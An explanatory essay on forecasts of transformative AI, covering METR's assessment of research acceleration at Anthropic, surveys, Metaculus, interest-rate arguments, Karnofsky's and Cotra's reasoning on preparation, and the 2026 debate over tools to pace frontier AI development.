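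The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again after METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with the project about the odds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under".

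METR's finding is important but hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The central estimate is that Anthropic's internal capability score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the rise. If they are right, less of the acceleration will be self-reinforcing, and it could end when spending growth slows.

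Mowshowitz takes the twofold acceleration to mean that events are several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz is describing the pace of progress inside a single company and Naam is describing how much work AI can do unaided. An AI system that fails many short tasks can still speed up research if people catch its failures. In the scenario's later stages, AI replaces those people, which requires the reliability that Naam finds missing.

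### Surveys and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting other events. In April and May 2026, it asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

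The experts' date sounds earlier than it is because it is conditional. The panel's answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of the 80% chance that the condition holds. However, the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

AI Impacts, a research project, asks people who publish at machine-learning conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047 in its 2023 survey and is now 2042. But the answers depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, and the median answer was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two 2023 dates should be close. The gap of almost 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

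AI researchers' record on narrower questions is also difficult to judge. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk, graded an earlier survey that covered 32 milestones, such as providing phone banking as well as a person, which the median respondent had expected by 2022. It found that deciding when AI had first reached a milestone was hard and subjective. People who publish on AI know a great deal about its methods, but few have practice at forecasting.

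Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect earlier dates and can revise them at any time. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. The weaker system must pass tests that include a version of the Turing test and an old video game. The stronger one must also assemble a model car from instructions, so slow progress in robotics could delay it. Neither system has to affect the economy.

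### Interest rates

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish look for a forecast in bond prices. If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save now. If they expect AI to kill them, they have no reason to save for later at all. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings, so widespread belief in TAI should raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation). In a standard model,

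real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, θ at 1, expected growth of 1.8% a year and no risk of extinction, the rate is 2.8%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%. When the three economists published their argument in January 2023, 30-year real rates in the United States were below 2%. They concluded that markets did not expect TAI within that time.

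This is good evidence that investors as a group were not confident of TAI, but weak evidence that they thought it impossible. If every investor thought there was a 10% chance that growth would jump to 30% in ten years and stay there, the same model would put the 30-year rate at about 3.2%, up from 2.8%. At a 50% chance, the rate would be about 5.1%. A long-term bond's payments are worth most to investors in futures without the jump, so its price mostly reflects those futures. Many other things can change interest rates by half a percentage point, including government borrowing and the cost of building data centres.

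The argument also assumes that investors who foresee TAI would push rates up. But they might buy shares in chip companies instead. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down. Investors could also be wrong, since markets have no experience of a change like this and a trader who bets on a distant event may run out of money before it happens.

### What each forecast dates

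| Forecast | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | About 2050 | Software that could speed up growth tenfold |
| Cotra, 2022 | 2040 | The same, with a lower bar |
| Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures | 2030 | AGI |
| METR's trend, extended | May 2027 to March 2028 | Half of month-long software tasks |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2026 | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | An automated coder |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | 2027 | An intelligence explosion |
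| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 and October 2032 | AI that passes a set of tests |
| AI Impacts | 2042 | Machines better and cheaper at every task |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | AI better than strong professionals at all non-physical work |
| Interest rates, January 2023 | Not expected within 30 years | Explosive growth or extinction |

Of the estimates here, only Cotra's forecasts and the interest-rate argument define the event by its effect on the world. The others estimate when AI will gain a particular ability, so getting a date for TAI means adding the time between that ability and its effects. Under the PASTA definition, after coding is automated, the rest of AI research and all the other sciences remain to be automated. Under the economists' definition, firms must also adopt the technology, and the gains must appear in productivity statistics.

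That delay could be months if automated research quickly produces much better AI, or decades if physical work and slow adoption hold growth back. A forecaster could therefore accept Kokotajlo's date for an intelligence explosion and still expect growth of 20% a year no earlier than the 2040s. The surveys, by contrast, can give a date that is too late, because AI could transform the world before it is better than people at every task.

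## Why short timelines are taken seriously

Many people who plan for an early arrival of TAI think only that the chance is high enough to act on, not that early arrival is likely. Someone who gives TAI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years expects that it won't, but may still prepare for it, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. This weaker claim can hold even if forecasts are very uncertain. But a small chance is worth acting on only if people can do something useful about it without giving up too much, so anyone making the claim has to argue that preparation is worthwhile as well as that the probability is high enough.

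### Karnofsky's 10%

When Karnofsky defined TAI in 2016, he estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1%. He also wrote that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the likelihood of TAI in the coming decades.

In the best survey Karnofsky could find, Müller and Bostrom asked leading researchers when there would be a 10% chance of AI that could do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky gave this little weight because respondents seemed to answer off the cuff and might be unusually enthusiastic about AI. He relied more on long discussions with his technical advisers. They had found no obstacle that clearly required many major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error,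 and their combined views suggested a chance of at least 10%.

Outsiders could not check those conversations, and Karnofsky did not expect his post to convince them. His figure shows what a careful funder came to believe, but it gives other people little new evidence about AI.

### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens to torture a trillion people by magic if he refuses. The man can't be certain that the threat is false, and if he multiplies even a tiny probability by a trillion victims, he will conclude that he should hand over the wallet. Critics object that some arguments about AI also combine a vast outcome with a probability that nobody has grounds for.

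Karnofsky holds that failing to prove a probability very low is no reason to call it reasonably high, and he had rejected arguments of that kind before, including some about AI. He thought his 10% estimate was different because his investigation could have led to a lower number, for example if his advisers had listed more unsolved problems, and more varied ones. He also gave a chance of 5% or less to other advances that might have looked about as likely, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

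This answers the objection about the arrival of TAI, but not about the chance that any one grant makes a difference. If a $1 million grant has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, the case for it again depends on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast outcome. One reply is that each grant is a small share of a large effort, as each vote is in an election. That reply works only if the whole effort has a realistic chance of helping, which Karnofsky's 10% doesn't measure.

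### The burden of proof

TAI would be such an extreme event that many people want very strong evidence before they take a forecast of it seriously. In 2016, Karnofsky agreed that the burden of proof was fairly high, but not that it was overwhelming. The agricultural and industrial revolutions had already happened, and each had arguably made another such transition more likely by speeding up innovation. Surveys also implied at least a 90% chance of TAI within 200 years. Spread evenly, that would give about a 9% chance in the first 20 years, before taking recent progress into account.

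Karnofsky returned to the question in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 post that put the chance of TAI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He suggested that when a claim sounds too wild, people usually have a simple comparison in mind that makes it look unlikely. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain why her company differs from all the failed start-ups whose founders expected the same. Karnofsky therefore looked for comparisons that would make his own figures look too high.

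One is the record of failure so far. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for events that have never happened, gives the chance of a first success within the next m years after N years of failure as

m / (N + m + 1)

If people began trying to build general AI in 1956, they had failed for 65 years by 2021, so the chance of success in the next 15 years would be 15/81, or about 19%. After 2,000 years of failure, it would be 0.7%. The rule's estimates are too high, because it would have given AI a 50% chance of success in its first year. Open Philanthropy's report *Semi-informative Priors* adapts the method and estimates an 8% chance by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. These figures are lower than Karnofsky's, but close enough that moderately good evidence about AI itself could raise them to his.

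Researchers were too optimistic about AI between 1956 and 1973, when Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. In 2016, Karnofsky thought there was a substantial chance that he and his colleagues would have believed them. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as likely to come soon, and the excitement of the early 1980s was about commercial programs for narrow tasks. So there seems to have been only one major false alarm about human-level AI, which is too few to discredit later forecasts, though it does show that a whole field can be wrong.

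Karnofsky also thinks it is reasonable to doubt TAI because growth has been steady for so long. He thinks the long history of acceleration makes a further jump less surprising, but he admits the lack of recent acceleration made him especially sceptical of TAI by 2036.

One objection to Karnofsky's claim that this may be the most important century of all is that its prior probability is low. If humanity's past and future together last between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, any given century has at most a 0.1% chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that this century is unusual in many ways, including its fast growth and the invention of computers. The objection has little bearing on TAI, which could arrive this century without making it the most important one.

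In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky concedes that the discussion of AI timelines is small, homogeneous and insular, and that no established field studies the question. He compares waiting for such a field to emerge with ignoring a new pandemic because it doesn't fit any familiar pattern. He also argues that taking short timelines seriously is the best way to attract critics who might refute them. These are good reasons to investigate and make modest preparations, but weaker reasons to do anything very expensive, because an insular group can overlook the same mistake for years.

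### What preparation is worth

Suppose that L is the average loss to expect if TAI arrives and nobody has prepared, counting the good outcomes as well as the bad. If TAI has a probability p of arriving in the period, and preparation would remove a fraction f of the loss, then

expected loss avoided = p × f × L

If p is 10% and f is 20%, preparation is worth up to 2% of L. If p is 1%, Karnofsky's more cautious figure, it is worth up to 0.2% of L. These are upper limits because they assume that people finish the preparation in time and that it does no harm.

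If L were as bad as losing a year of world output, 2% of it would be about a week's output. The argument therefore needs only a large loss and preparation that works, not astronomical stakes. Its weak point is f, which forecasters have put far less effort into estimating than p. Nobody knows whether existing safety research would remove 20% of the loss or 0.2%, and that difference changes the answer by a factor of 100.

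### Measures that take years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that for some problems, it would be too late to start preparing after clear signs of TAI appear. If people could prepare just as well then, they would save money by waiting, and even a convincing argument for preparation wouldn't be a reason to start now.

New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and AI may not speed this up much while people still have to agree to them. Officials and company heads also hold their posts for years, so most of those in charge during a sudden acceleration will have been chosen before it began.

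Suppose the 10% chance is spread evenly over 20 years, at 0.5 percentage points a year, and a measure takes five years to complete. If people start it now, it will be ready in time for 7.5 of the 10 points. If they wait ten years, it will be ready in time for only 2.5. With f at 20%, the delay cuts the measure's value from 1.5% of the loss to 0.5%.

Some opportunities also disappear. Two rival countries might agree to share the benefits of superintelligence before they know who will win the race to build it, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of a vastly richer world to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to share. Machine-learning researchers can influence AI companies today by refusing to work for the reckless ones, but they would lose most of that influence once AI did their jobs.

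MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting only some preparations early. They would leave those for nanotechnology mostly for later, because it will probably arrive after AI that can help manage it.

### Cotra on the last year before superintelligence

The leading AI companies plan to use AI to make later AI safe. Cotra discussed this plan in an interview recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. She thinks that, by default, there might be only about 12 months between the automation of AI research and superintelligence that people can't control. In that time, companies would have to move a large part of their AI workforce from improving AI to protective work, such as alignment research and defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

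She thinks the plan would most likely fail because companies wouldn't follow it. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety, because its competitors would be close behind. The AI might also be excellent at AI research but poor at designing policy or running a factory.

Cotra therefore wants people to concentrate now on work that takes a long time or that AI will be worst at. Her examples include stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines. An idea such as a treaty between the United States and China also takes years to become familiar enough for politicians to consider. Governments need to remove the red tape that stops officials from using AI, or they will be trying to regulate companies that work far faster than they do.

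People also need to know when the period has begun. According to 80,000 Hours' written summary of the interview (2026), she wants companies to report their best internal test scores at fixed intervals, not only when they release a product. She also wants them to report how much of their code AI both writes and reviews. Otherwise, a company could automate its research without outsiders noticing.

If the warning signs appeared, Cotra would try to stretch the transition from one year to ten or twenty. She prefers slow, continuous progress to a ten-year pause, because progress might jump when the pause ended. Her one-year estimate is a judgement, and it could be much too short if the need for experiments and chips slows AI research. Most of the measures she wants taken early would still be useful even then.

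### Doubts about the figures

A figure such as 10% can make a guess look like a measurement. Karnofsky replies in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) that he uses such estimates to set rough limits on when TAI might come, not to pick a year. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, an outside check, found his 2021 probabilities reasonable given the technical reports behind them. But Open Philanthropy produced many of those reports while he was helping to run it, so the check mainly shows that he summarised them fairly.

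How precisely we need to estimate the chance of TAI depends on the cost of the action. A measure that costs 0.1% of L and removes 20% of the loss is worth taking if the chance of TAI is above 0.5%. If the same measure cost 1% of L, the chance would have to be above 5%. Someone who thinks Karnofsky's figure is ten times too high would therefore still have reason to take the measure at the lower cost, but not at the higher one.

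### The costs of acting too early

In the same interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, imagined a foundation that sees early signs of an intelligence explosion, spends $10 billion, and then finds that nothing has come of it. Cotra took this risk seriously. She suggested that funders regularly test whether AI can do the work they pay for, and spend more on it as it improves. They could also own shares in chip companies, which would probably rise in value if computing became expensive just when they needed it.

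MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest limiting the cost by making commitments that take effect only under stated conditions. A company might promise stronger safeguards if tests show that its model has a dangerous ability. Until then, the promise costs little more than the tests. But a company may abandon a voluntary promise once it becomes expensive to keep.

Early warnings can also damage the credibility of the people who make them. Someone who announces that TAI will arrive in 2027 will be easy to dismiss in 2028 if it hasn't. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of TAI arriving in 2027 avoids this problem, since events given that chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, but a single outcome is then weak evidence of whether the forecast was good.

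The most serious danger is that warnings make AI advance faster. A government that believes TAI will bring decisive power has a reason to build it first. Amodei, one of the advisers behind Karnofsky's estimate, now runs one of the companies competing to build it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that faster algorithmic progress today could slow a later intelligence explosion by leaving less room for sudden improvement. If they are wrong about how much room is left, faster progress would only bring the danger closer. Stockpiles and reporting rules are much safer because they don't make AI more capable.

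### Leverage and slower worlds

People who plan only for the next ten years could be unprepared if TAI arrives later. By Karnofsky's 2021 figures, TAI had roughly a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a further 57% chance of arriving between then and 2100. So about 85% of the probability of arrival this century was after 2036.

The usual reply is that work done now counts for more if TAI comes soon, which is called leverage. Christiano guesses that it counts for ten times as much. On Karnofsky's figures, the early period would then account for 64% of the work's expected value, compared with 26% if the work counted for only twice as much. Leverage applies only to work that people can finish in time. A 15-year programme to train new experts is worth almost nothing if TAI arrives in five years, but it might be one of the best investments if TAI arrives in thirty.

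Expecting TAI soon can also lead people to put off work they should do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that searching for drugs by today's methods has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster. But if researchers put off the search and AI takes 30 years, patients will wait a long time for drugs that researchers could have found without it.

These uncertainties are a reason to build resilience, meaning the ability to withstand many kinds of shock whenever they come. People who expect slow adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can support this without accepting any forecast of TAI. MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour measures that help in many possible futures. But resilience can't fully replace forecasting, because governments still have to decide how much to spend this year and which threats to prepare for. Stockpiling masks, for example, wouldn't stop a small group from using AI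 to seize power.

| Action | If TAI arrives within ten years | If it arrives much later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles and vaccine capacity | Protect against diseases designed with AI | Protect against ordinary pandemics, though supplies expire |
| Better access to AI for officials | Helps governments keep up | Improves ordinary public services |
| Regular reports on companies' internal AI | Give warning of automated research | Give better data for forecasts |
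| Safeguards that apply only after a trigger | Are ready when needed | Cost little |
| Money held back to buy AI labour | Pays for protective work at the critical time | Delays other useful grants |
| Leaving drug discovery to future AI | Saves wasted effort | Delays treatments by decades |
| A long pause starting now | Gains time for safety work | Delays AI's benefits for little gain |

The first four actions are easy to defend under either timeline. The case for the other three depends heavily on the date, so anyone who recommends them needs better evidence than a rough estimate of 10%.

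### Whether to slow AI down

In 2026, people inside AI companies began to call publicly for a way to slow AI development. Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). By early August, it had 1,324 signatures, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

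The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the means to slow AI if that ever became necessary, which is different from asking for an immediate slowdown. Someone who thought TAI unlikely within ten years could have signed, because the tools would take years to develop and nobody would have to use them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement.

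The signers turned to the government because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing no matter what the others do, although all would be better off if they stopped together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the day after the statement that he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown.

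Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators make a company easier to check but don't slow it down, and the steps that would slow AI still depended on agreement between competitors or governments.

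Kokotajlo wants a much longer slowdown. Under his "Plan A", as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, countries would stop racing and spend about a decade developing AI more slowly and transparently. Even then, economic growth would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan therefore assumes that TAI is close and that governments can control its pace.

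Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the news site ETV Bharat. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Someone could hold either position and still expect TAI soon. A company head may believe that each developer can judge when to delay its own product, and a president who expects TAI soon may be more determined that his country get it first. The disagreement in 2026 was therefore as much about who could slow AI, and what would be lost by slowing it, as about when TAI would arrive.
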